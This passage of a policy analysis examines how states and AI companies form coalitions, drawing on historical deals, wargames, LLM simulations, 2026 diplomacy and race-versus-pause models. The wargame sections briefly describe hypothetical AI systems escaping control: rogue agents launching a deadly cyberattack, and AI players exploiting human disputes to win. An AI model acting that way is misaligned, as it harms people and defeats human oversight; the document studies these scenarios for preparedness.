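If Roosevelt had asked Congress to approve the Quebec Agreement, he might have had to remove the British veto, and he would have risked exposing a secret weapon. For an AI deal, an analyst can list everyone with the power to block or reverse it, including legislatures, courts, company boards and suppliers, and check which of them know its terms. A narrower deal that these parties accept may last longer than a generous one that depends on two leaders.

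Five cases can't show how often these conditions work. All five involve the US, and all are famous, partly because something dramatic happened in them. Coalitions that never formed, or that worked without attracting much attention, are harder to find and might suggest different conditions.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments ran the wartime bomb project, but private companies lead in AI. These companies can have customers, investors and data centres in several countries, so an agreement between two governments may not bind the people doing the work. RCA and SEMATECH are therefore closer precedents than the Quebec Agreement for many AI scenarios. Involving companies also means that more people could undo a deal, so their consent matters more.

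Software is easier to copy than a milling machine or a stock of uranium. If Britain sent a ton of ore to the US, Britain had one ton less, and both governments could count it. A company can share a model's weights and still have them, and a thief can copy them without anything obviously going missing. Atomic secrets leaked too, but a country with stolen bomb designs still had to build huge plants, while a country with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them.

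Controls on physical equipment could still work, because chips can't be copied like files. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Having fewer suppliers to control might make the task easier for an AI hardware coalition than it was for CoCom, whose lists covered many kinds of goods from many suppliers.

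Belfield adds that the comparison would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large groups of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a fixed amount of compute to keep improving, so their proposed agreement would restrict some research as well as chips. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the compute their agreement would allow. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after two years.

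Speed is a more serious problem for the comparison. Belfield notes that the international system for nuclear energy took decades to build. The US and Britain took ten years to move from their limited deal of 1948 to the broad one of 1958, and the Justice Department sued RCA eleven years after the company was created. An AI coalition might become useless or overwhelmingly powerful before a legislature or court could act. If AI advances quickly, those able to undo a deal in time may be mainly presidents, chief executives and the companies that supply chips and power.

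Detection would also have to be much faster. If a cheat went undetected for three years, as Toshiba Machine did, its AI could become eight times as capable in that time, even if AI capability only doubled every year.

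## What role-play games and computer simulations show

Games and simulations can explore how states and companies might behave if a technology doubled in capability every few months, which past alliances can't show. But the designers decide who takes part, what each player can do and what counts as winning, and these choices all affect which coalitions form.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is probably the best documented of these games. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea for it after joining a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin and colleagues began with more than 30 free-form events of 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, from presidents and generals to campaigners, and a facilitator decided whether their actions worked.

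Later games have fixed teams, usually the US, China and one technology company from each. Each team has scores for assets such as military strength, cyber power, diplomatic influence and money, as well as a supply of AI researchers, called "talent". In each turn, which represents a year or two, the teams negotiate and then choose their actions, some public and some secret. A technology tree sets out which discoveries a team must make before it can attempt more advanced ones.

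Teams roll dice to determine whether their research succeeds, with one die for each unit of talent assigned to a project. If a project needed at least one six, a team with five units would succeed 60% of the time, compared with 17% for a team with one unit. Taking researchers from a rival can therefore be as useful as hiring more. After the rolls, the facilitator describes how the world has changed, including any unrest the new technology has caused.

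### Patterns in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on the facilitators' experience of 43 role-play games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed blocs along national lines. China and its company acted almost as a single player, while American companies deceived their own government more often than the Chinese company did.

American companies may be able to do this because they need their government less, like the more independent labs in the earlier bargaining example. But players may also have been acting out what they already believed. For example, a player who thinks Chinese executives obey Beijing will probably obey Beijing when playing one.

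Coalitions also changed as the games went on. Players tended to set up joint bodies in the middle of a game. Towards the end, governments formed partnerships with their companies or nationalised them, and the side in second place often attacked the leader. The commitment problem predicts such attacks when a rival expects to have no bargaining power left after the leader wins.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and they often broke the agreements they made. In almost all of the early games, players put all their spare resources into more advanced AI, even when it was unclear what they would gain and earlier advances had caused trouble. Avin and colleagues found that cooperation was easier if it started early, or if players saw a shared danger such as an unsafe system close to completion.

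### The Singapore Agreement

In one online game, two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Alphabet and Tencent. The American players wanted to halt work on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. After about six years of game time, they reached a deal with the other three teams, called the Singapore Agreement after the voice channel where they negotiated it. The United States would police Alphabet's research, China would police Tencent's, and all four teams would share their safety findings.

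The agreement didn't cover companies that the facilitator controlled, and they continued their research. Alphabet and Tencent used some of their influence to press other companies to stop, but not all of those companies stopped.

China had also been secretly building up its cyber power since the first turn. In one draft of the agreement, China promised not to hack anyone and to give up a point of cyber power. The Chinese player left this promise out of the next draft, and an American player signed that draft in a hurry without noticing the omission.

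When China came close to a decisive advantage in cyber power, the Americans cheated by privately telling Alphabet that they would ignore any research it did on autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went further and openly developed human-level decision-making, the last step before an attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The player reasoned that somebody would build AGI soon, and that Alphabet had done more safety research than anyone else. The Americans had already used both their actions for that turn, so they didn't stop it.

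China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. Alphabet had only one unit of talent left, and its attempt to build AGI failed. The Americans offered to join a Chinese-led coalition, but their dice roll failed and Congress refused. The US launched nuclear weapons at Chinese technology companies, but China's cyber forces were too spread out to destroy, and China won.

The four-party coalition broke down because the US expected to be powerless against China within a turn or two. The secret deal between the US and Alphabet then failed even faster, because Alphabet wanted AGI and the US wanted only a defence against China. The American player later concluded that a Chinese victory would have been better than a disaster for everyone, and regretted not demanding much more before breaking the agreement.

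### How far to trust these games

The facilitators designed the game and wrote the study of it. Written records cover only 17 of the 43 games, so accounts of the other 26 rely on memory. If the records showed a pattern in 10 of those 17 games, it could have occurred in 10 to 36 of the 43, or 23% to 84%. The study is therefore useful for finding out what can happen, but not for estimating how often it would.

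Facilitators can also miss private deals. In the facilitator's summary of the Singapore game, Alphabet broke the agreement on its own, but the American and Alphabet players both describe the US government's promise to ignore the breach. Someone who read only the summary would not know that a government and a company had secretly formed a coalition.

The choice of teams may have produced the national blocs. Four teams can split into two pairs in only three ways, so the national pairs would form a third of the time even if teams paired off at random. Each company also had only one government that could regulate or nationalise it. Usually no other company from the same country had its own player, so two American companies, for example, could not unite against Washington.

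In early trials, other actors had little effect on the outcome. That may be true of the real world, but the designers may also have given them too little to bargain with. A Dutch government that could stop exports from ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, would be a much stronger player than a Europe that could only pass laws and make statements.

Many players came from circles that worry about the risks of AI, so they probably tried harder than real officials would to reach safety agreements. The broken agreements are therefore more convincing as evidence, because even people who wanted to slow down often failed to. But the games are less useful for judging whether governments would reach agreements at all, since a team of trade officials might never have proposed one.

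Games may exaggerate betrayal for other reasons. Players don't have to live with the results, and near the end they know that little time is left to punish a cheat. In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues encouraged players to choose, about one time in ten, an action they thought only 10% likely. This helped reveal unusual possibilities, but it means a surprising coalition in one of those games doesn't show that such coalitions are common.

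### RAND's crisis exercises

The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises about sudden crises. It has held hundreds of them for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's reports on individual scenarios share the main title *Infinite Potential*. The first, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (October 2025), covers a scenario called Two Moonshots. A later one, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

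The Robot Insurgency scenario is the most informative about coalitions. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times with a total of 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). All 50 played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

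Players wanted very different things from China depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted China in a broad international coalition. If they blamed an AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that the US could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

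Suppose the US would gain 10 points from working with China if AI agents had caused a crisis, but lose 20 if China had. Cooperation would make sense only if Washington put the chance that China was responsible below one in three. Evidence that lowered its estimate from 40% to 30% could lead the US to treat China as a partner instead of an enemy, even though nobody's power or interests had changed. A scenario writer therefore needs to decide what each side believes about the cause of a crisis, as well as what the cause is.

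The exercise shows what Americans might propose, but not whether China would agree, because nobody played China. China might suspect that the US had released the agents itself. Nobody played an AI company either, although the players expected to need companies' help to analyse the agents and shut down robots. In all four runs, players wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis, which suggests that they didn't expect to build enough trust during one.

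### A pause led by Washington or Beijing

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, runs games that can begin within a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One player controls the AI systems and draws their goals from a set of possibilities. Some goals suit humans, some conflict with human interests, and some do both.

One participant has compared two of these games. In "Plan A", the US government was unusually competent and unusually worried about losing control of AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these qualities, while most other actors behaved as the players expected them to in reality. China could not get a pause, and the AI systems won.

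The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed, the US would probably win the race, although it might lose control of its own AI. China therefore had reason to accept almost any American deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed a pause, it had little to offer the US, which was ahead and didn't care much about the risk. Even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, were afraid to support it against the US. This fits Aarne and Petrie's model of a state that expects to win.

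Two games are very little evidence, and they may have differed in more than which country was in charge. Optimal China began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and one of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. A better test would give both governments the same amount of time and have the players swap sides.

Optimal China also showed how a crisis can create bargaining power. Missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If those factories add 3% to the world's compute each month and an attack destroys 80% of that compute, their monthly output becomes 15% of what is left. Such an attack may make a state or company indispensable even if it seemed replaceable at the start of the scenario.

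Something similar happened during a power struggle inside an American AI company. Because the AI systems were partly designed to obey their standing instructions, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could rewrite those instructions. A scenario writer who lists only chief executives and lab heads would miss the staff who run the data centre, who could be the most valuable allies in such a struggle.

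The AI systems used disagreements between people to advance their own goals, and systems with different instructions often came into conflict. At one point, one company's systems made up more than half of all AI systems in the game. The five largest groups controlled about 90% of the compute, money and access to powerful people. A game this concentrated may need only a few AI players, but one in which many people run their own advanced systems would need more.

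### Language models as players

Games with human players are slow to run, so some researchers use language models as the players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates the dispute over American efforts to acquire Greenland from Denmark. In each game, language models played the US, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. They chose from eight actions, such as making an offer, applying economic pressure, appealing to an institution or conceding. The study covers eight models and 3,604 completed games.

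In its theory, whether a member of an alliance resists depends on how many others it expects to resist. Suppose that standing up to the US is worth 3 to each NATO member that takes part, but brings a total loss of 10, which the participants share equally. With three participants, each ends up 0.33 worse off. With four, each gains 0.5, so a member joins if it expects at least three others to do so. Denmark can make resistance more likely by committing first, because the others then need to find fewer partners.

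This is the opposite of Barrett's treaty model, in which members have more reason to leave as a coalition grows. One reason is that Adl and Williams give the benefit of upholding the rule against coercion only to members that resist. If members that stay quiet also benefit, they again have a reason to free-ride. The simulation can't show which version is more realistic, because a single player represents all of NATO and its members can't make separate choices.

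The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models escalated. With neutral English prompts, they chose escalating actions 10.7% of the time. This rose to 28.6% when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion, but only to 10.9% when it emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. Rates also varied by model, from 8.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7% for Kimi K2.6. A simulation that used only one of these models could therefore make the same alliance look stable or unstable, depending on the model.

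The overall escalation rate was 16.1% with an openly disruptive Russia and 22.2% without one, although Adl and Williams had expected a disruptive Russia to make the others more aggressive. They suggest that Russia's visible disruption may have encouraged the others to show restraint and turn to institutions. This would be consistent with Walt's view that a common threat holds states together, but the models may simply have been repeating patterns in their training data about NATO and Russia.

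The data have a serious flaw. A stand-in program generated some of the games, and Adl and Williams could confirm only 2,185 of the 3,615 games in their archive as played by real models. None of the confirmed games was in Danish or Chinese, so they base their main conclusions on the English games. But that sample has almost exactly 30 choices for each of the 2,572 English games, so it seems to include all of them, even the 387 (15%) that they couldn't confirm.

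The coercive wording probably increased escalation despite this problem. The worst case for this conclusion is that every choice in the unconfirmed games was escalating under the coercive prompt and none was under the neutral prompt. Even then, if these games are spread evenly across prompts, the real models would have escalated about 16% of the time under the coercive prompt, compared with 12.6% under the neutral one.

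Another of the study's main findings is much weaker. Adl and Williams report that the US gained concessions peacefully in 58 games, or 1.9% of those they counted. But 49 of the 58 were in Danish or Chinese, languages in which they had no confirmed games. The rate in English was 0.4%. They also had no humans play the same game for comparison, and developers have since released newer models.

In a smaller simulation from 2026, Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek, over three turns that each represent a year. In test runs, a breakthrough in AI safety made the companies more open, while partial nationalisation made them hoard resources. The models that acted as judges rated outcomes for the world as better in runs where the companies sent each other messages.

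The scoring rules also shaped how the companies behaved. When the designers gave more weight to resources, the models bought chips and invested money. When they gave more weight to good conduct, the models were more honest and competed less for compute. The models always told the truth about their actions, and the list of actions didn't include signing an agreement. The simulation can therefore show companies becoming more or less friendly, but not whether they would form a binding coalition or betray one.

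### Whether role-play predicts anything

Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as preparedness, and RAND doesn't present them as forecasts. But some evidence suggests that role-play can help with prediction. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) described nine real conflicts to people and asked what the parties had decided. Organisational behaviour students who tried to imagine themselves in each party's position were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates who did the same were right 31% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. When groups of students took the roles and negotiated, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

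In an earlier test, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (Green, 2002) found that role-players correctly predicted the outcomes of six conflicts 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people who used unaided judgement. A scenario writer who has calculated a core or a Shapley value should therefore ask a few people to play through the negotiation. If they reject a division that ought to be stable, the calculation may have left out something they care about.

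These results don't carry over easily to AI. The conflicts, which included disputes over nurses' pay, a company takeover and river water, had already ended, so the people who wrote the role descriptions could know which details had turned out to matter. Forecasters also chose from a short list that included the correct answer, and nobody can write such a list for an AI race ten years ahead.

The tests also covered one decision at a time, whereas an AI game involves many. If players had a 60% chance of getting each decision right, independently of the others, they would get five in a row right about 8% of the time. The players would also depend on the facilitator's guesses about technology. Role-play is therefore more useful for a narrow question, such as whether two labs would accept a particular inspection deal, than for predicting how a whole scenario ends.

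### Designing a game that could reveal other coalitions

The exercises so far have mostly been unsuited to finding coalitions that cross borders or form inside organisations.

| Exercise | Players | Games | What it can't easily show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually the US, China and one company from each | 43 | Companies from one country uniting against their government |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | US officials | 4 | Whether China or a company would accept a deal |
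| AI Futures games | Governments, labs, safety researchers and AI systems | 2 compared | How often any coalition forms |
| Greenland simulation | Six roles played by language models | 3,604 | Splits among NATO members |
| Four-company simulation | Four companies played by their own models | Dozens | Signed agreements |

A game that could reveal these coalitions would need at least two companies in each leading country, and a middle power that controlled something the others couldn't quickly replace. It would also need separate players for some sub-units, such as lab heads or data centre managers, and those players would need something to trade. A lab head, for example, could threaten to take researchers elsewhere or delay a project.

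Players in the same organisation should have different private goals and separate scores. The lab head might gain from safe development and from staying employed, while the chief executive gains from profit and market share. Several players should also be able to win together. In the Singapore game, either one side won or everyone lost, which gave even cooperative players a reason to defect near the end.

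In a role-play game, lab heads in different countries can't form a coalition if they can speak only through their governments, so they need a private channel, with some risk that their superiors will discover it. To prevent last-minute betrayals, the facilitator could roll a die after each turn from the fourth onwards and end the game only on a six. Players would then always have at least a five-in-six chance of another turn in which to punish a cheat.

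Someone who didn't design the game should keep the records. After each turn, every player could privately write down whom they are working with, what they have promised and whom they expect to betray them. Comparing these notes would reveal secret coalitions the facilitator had missed and cases where only one player believed there was a coalition. The designers should decide before the game what counts as a coalition, so they can't adjust the definition later to make the results more compelling.

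To find out what causes a coalition, researchers would need to run the same scenario in two versions that differ in only one respect. Suppose that lab heads form a cross-border coalition in 60% of games when they have a private channel and 30% when they don't. Researchers would need about 84 games, 42 of each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Intelligence Rising's facilitators took almost four years to run 43 games.

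Designers could use language models for early screening by having them play hundreds of games with different rules, provided that the designers check that real models produced every answer. They should use several models and vary the wording, because the choice of model and the wording both changed the results so much in the Greenland study. Human groups could then play the few versions in which the models formed unexpected coalitions. These groups should include people who have worked in companies and governments, because Avin and colleagues found that many players had little idea what a technology executive or lab head could do.

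## States with states

In the autumn of 2026, governments took steps towards three coalitions on AI: a bloc led by the US, an understanding between the US and China, and a group of middle powers that wants common rules for whoever builds the most capable models. None requires much of its members yet, and many states belong to more than one.

### A US-led bloc

Pax Silica began in December 2025 as an American plan to protect AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven at the launch, so press figures are worth checking against the texts.

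On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks, and promised to protect them together. They also called for stronger enforcement of each country's protective policies and proposed five working groups.

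Pax Silica has no shared list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports to China, as the Chinese news site Guancha points out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Its funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum would be less than 0.04% of the $700 billion that five American technology companies may spend this year.

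The main reason to join Pax Silica is that its members' resources complement each other. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads it, told the *Financial Times* that the technology to design a chip, the machines to make it and the port that ships it may be in three different countries. A new member with any of these makes the others safer, so the bloc has good reason to keep growing. The European Commission, which signed for the EU in June, gives similar reasons in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026): stronger supply chains, better coordination among allies and new business for European companies.

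France, however, has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). Tao writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in highlighting European disagreements, but takes the quotation from the broadcaster Euronews. The Commission replied that the declaration isn't legally binding, which makes it easier to join and to ignore.

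Members' own citizens may object once the bloc starts building. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government has to tell people it needs their land before it can build a hub, though not before it signs a declaration. A scenario should therefore list at least two players for the Philippines, the government and the people who could vote it out.

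The declaration doesn't name China, but Beijing treats it as hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson said on 16 November that countries shouldn't draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. China leads a group of its own, so its objection is probably aimed at states such as Kazakhstan that have joined both groups and might have to choose between them, though neither side has forced that choice so far.

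### Chip controls that need no coalition

The United States sometimes restricts chips without waiting for its partners. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before then, a Chinese lab could rent Nvidia chips in a third country without importing any. If the Chinese lab Moonshot loses this access completely, it expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

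The US needed its allies to make CoCom's export controls work during the Cold War. It can set the terms for Nvidia's chips by itself, because data centres have few substitutes for them, but a ban on chipmaking tools needs the Dutch government to stop ASML's exports. The US therefore has the most leverage over its allies on chips and the least on chipmaking tools.

The rule could also lead members to leave the bloc. States that host data centres give up Chinese customers, while the US gets most of the benefit from slowing Chinese labs. Singapore, Qatar and the UAE all want to be hosts, and they had signed the San Francisco Declaration only four days earlier. They will probably put up with the rule as long as the US keeps sending them chips. If American companies bought all the chips, or if Huawei could supply as many, the bargain would look much worse to them.

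Members also have to worry that the US will make a separate deal with China. If the US relaxed its chip controls in return for Chinese trade concessions, partners that had turned away Chinese business would have done so for nothing. This is a commercial form of the fear of abandonment, and events that same week gave members some reason for it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026. At their September meeting they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the odd wording of some later American documents.

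Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

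Neither promise appears in the declaration that the two leaders issued that day with President Putin, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. The declaration's four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and it doesn't mention AI. A promise known mainly from one side's television interview may be as fragile as Truman's spoken assurance to Attlee.

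Keeping a human involved in military decisions requires little of either state, because "involved" could mean anything from choosing the target to watching a screen. Nothing the leaders are reported to have agreed to would slow the development of AI. But the meetings show that the two governments can talk about AI while one of them tightens controls on the other, so a scenario can include negotiations between them while they are still rivals.

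### When a pause serves both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each superpower's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, but readers can check the argument for themselves. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state can win safely, lose safely, or suffer a catastrophe that ruins both. Four variables decide which choice is better:

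- The *capability gap* is how far one state is ahead.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- *Technological uncertainty* is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and what it would take.

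Roussel and colleagues assign a 15% risk of catastrophe to racing and none to pausing. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, and it includes disasters short of human extinction.

These variables produce four "worlds". In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would be so harmful that both states pause. In *Preemption*, each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe, so both race. In *Trust*, both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to be the only one that pauses. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, and the follower races because it sees a chance to catch up.

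A simplified version, with invented chances of winning, shows how the conditions work. Total defeat counts as 0 and catastrophe as −C. Two equal states each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 90% of the time. Catastrophe can happen only if the winner was racing. If W is 1, the comparison goes as follows:

1. If both pause, each expects 0.5.
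2. A state that races alone expects 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 once C is above 2.0, so from there neither gains by breaking a joint pause.
3. If both race, each expects 0.425 − 0.15C.
4. A state that pauses alone expects 0.1 − 0.135C. This beats racing only once C is above 21.7.

Between 2.0 and 21.7, the states are in the Trust world, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. The table shows how these limits change.

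| Two equal states | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone wins 90%, W = 1 | C below 2.0 | 2.0 to 21.7 | above 21.7 |
| Racing alone wins 70%, W = 1 | C below 0.9 | 0.9 to 2.8 | above 2.8 |
| Racing alone wins 90%, W = 0.7 | C below 1.1 | 1.1 to 14.9 | above 14.9 |

The second row represents greater uncertainty, under which a sprint is less likely to decide the race. Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier, as in the full model, and so does a smaller advantage for the winner. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would reduce that advantage, so it could partly substitute for a treaty.

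Subversion appears when the states are unequal. Suppose W is 1 and the leader wins 80% of the time if both states make the same choice, 95% if it races alone and 60% if only the follower races. Both states race when C is below 0.9, and both pause when C is above 2.3. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races. The US has a lead in 2026, so any scenario where Washington becomes alarmed before Beijing does should include this outcome.

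The results depend heavily on the risk of racing. If that risk is 5% instead of 15%, a joint pause between two equal states becomes stable only when C reaches about 7.9, rather than 2.0. The results also depend on the less worried government. If C is 10 for one of the equal states in the first row and 1 for the other, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will then race too.

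Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters from leading researchers and a finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is decent evidence about American voters but weak evidence about what Xi believes, and the model requires both governments to be worried. Two-way talks on superintelligence are slightly better evidence, though leaders can also hold talks to find out how far ahead the other side is.

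### The case for racing

The usual objection, that whoever stops will lose, applies to pausing alone but has little bearing on a pause that China also has to observe. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a pause by the US alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced over $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence. In the unequal example, pausing alone does cut the leader's chance of winning, from 80% to 60%.

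Someone who accepts the model can make a better argument for racing by disputing its inputs. Anyone who thinks that the risk of losing control is 2%, and that defeat by China would be nearly as bad as catastrophe, should favor racing. A state that expects to win may also refuse to cooperate, as in Aarne and Petrie's model. Another objection is that a pause might fail even if it were in both states' interest, because neither could check on the other. Roussel and colleagues concede this and claim only that self-interest doesn't rule out a pause.

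Racing also strains the coalition. If Washington tells its partners that it has to win, they will expect it to take their chips, power and researchers when these run short. A US–China pause would remove that pressure, but also much of the reason for Pax Silica.

### A draft agreement led by two states

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what a halt might look like. The US and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and would try to bring in every other country. The council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate because ASML is based there.

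The draft sorts the training of new models by the number of calculations it takes:

| Calculations | What the agreement would require |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | A ban |

Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, using records such as sales and power consumption data. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. They would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to enforce the limits on research. Existing models could stay in use during the halt, which might last for decades.

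Each superpower would also be free to verify the other's compliance by its own means, which matters because neither is likely to trust an international inspectorate that the other could influence. But each would have to accept foreign surveillance of an industry it regards as vital to its defence. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks, along with lost benefits from better AI, damage to industry and financial markets, and some risk of authoritarian misuse.

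The US would give up more than China, because a halt removes its lead. A halt is attractive to the government that is behind, even if it doesn't much fear losing control of AI. Washington would therefore agree only if it strongly feared catastrophe or got something in return, such as Chinese concessions on trade or Taiwan. Concessions on Taiwan could make the deal unacceptable to Japan and other American allies, whose cooperation the two superpowers would need to control chip production.

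The agreement could also fail from inside the council. Keeping the council small makes the rules quicker to change, but if both founders have to agree, either can block a tighter limit when algorithms improve. A new president could withdraw from the agreement. The commitment problem would return if one side believed the other was preserving its ability to restart faster, for example by building power plants and chip factories that the agreement allows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose working toward it in stages.

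An early stage might use the existing Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange reports of accidents and then agree on a definition of the systems neither side wants. For a scenario set within the next two years, this is much more plausible than the full draft, unless a serious accident frightens both governments at once.

### What middle powers can bargain with

Middle powers have a stake in any agreement between the superpowers but no part in the talks. One option is to back a superpower, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if that superpower wins the race without a ruinous war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects the vassal's independence when nothing forces it to. If each condition has a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager has about a 34% chance of success.

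The last condition is the hardest to secure because it is a commitment problem in which the vassal has no later chance to punish the patron for breaking its promise. A middle power could improve its odds by asking for benefits early, such as its own copies of models on its own chips. The wager also looks better to someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, since the patron would then never become all-powerful and the vassal would just have chosen a good supplier. Both cases are bandwagoning, but the vassal stakes its independence only if the patron becomes all-powerful.

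A more ambitious proposal is for middle powers to sign an agreement restraining superintelligence without waiting for the US or China. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The EU has roughly 18% of world GDP but less than 6% of the population, and would pass both thresholds if India joined it. The EU, Japan, the UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have only about 9% of the world's people, so without India or China they would need to add countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

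India would therefore have a strong bargaining position inside such a coalition, and in November it signed the American declaration. The thresholds are also based on size, but leverage over AI comes from a few suppliers. ASML's machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory matter more to a frontier developer than another 5% of world GDP. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea stayed out, an agreement could meet both thresholds and still have little power to stop anyone.

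An embargo on chipmaking tools and materials could hurt the superpowers, but only slowly, because it would limit the supply of new chips and leave existing data centres running. The US could retaliate at once by withholding chips, models or military protection. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for their defence, so they would probably join the embargo only if they feared superintelligence more than they feared China or North Korea. The embargo is more credible as a joint threat during negotiations than as a policy that members would have to maintain for years.

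Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has suggested a more modest strategy. Middle powers would trade their support for access to American models, with China as their outside option. The value of that option is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose access to US models is worth 100 to a country, and the country's support is worth 40 to the US. If they split the gains from a deal equally:

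- With no alternative, the country ends up with 70, so it in effect pays 30 for access.
- If Chinese models would be worth 70 to it, it ends up with 105, which is access plus a payment of 5.
- If the US would also lose 20 by seeing it turn to China, it ends up with 115.

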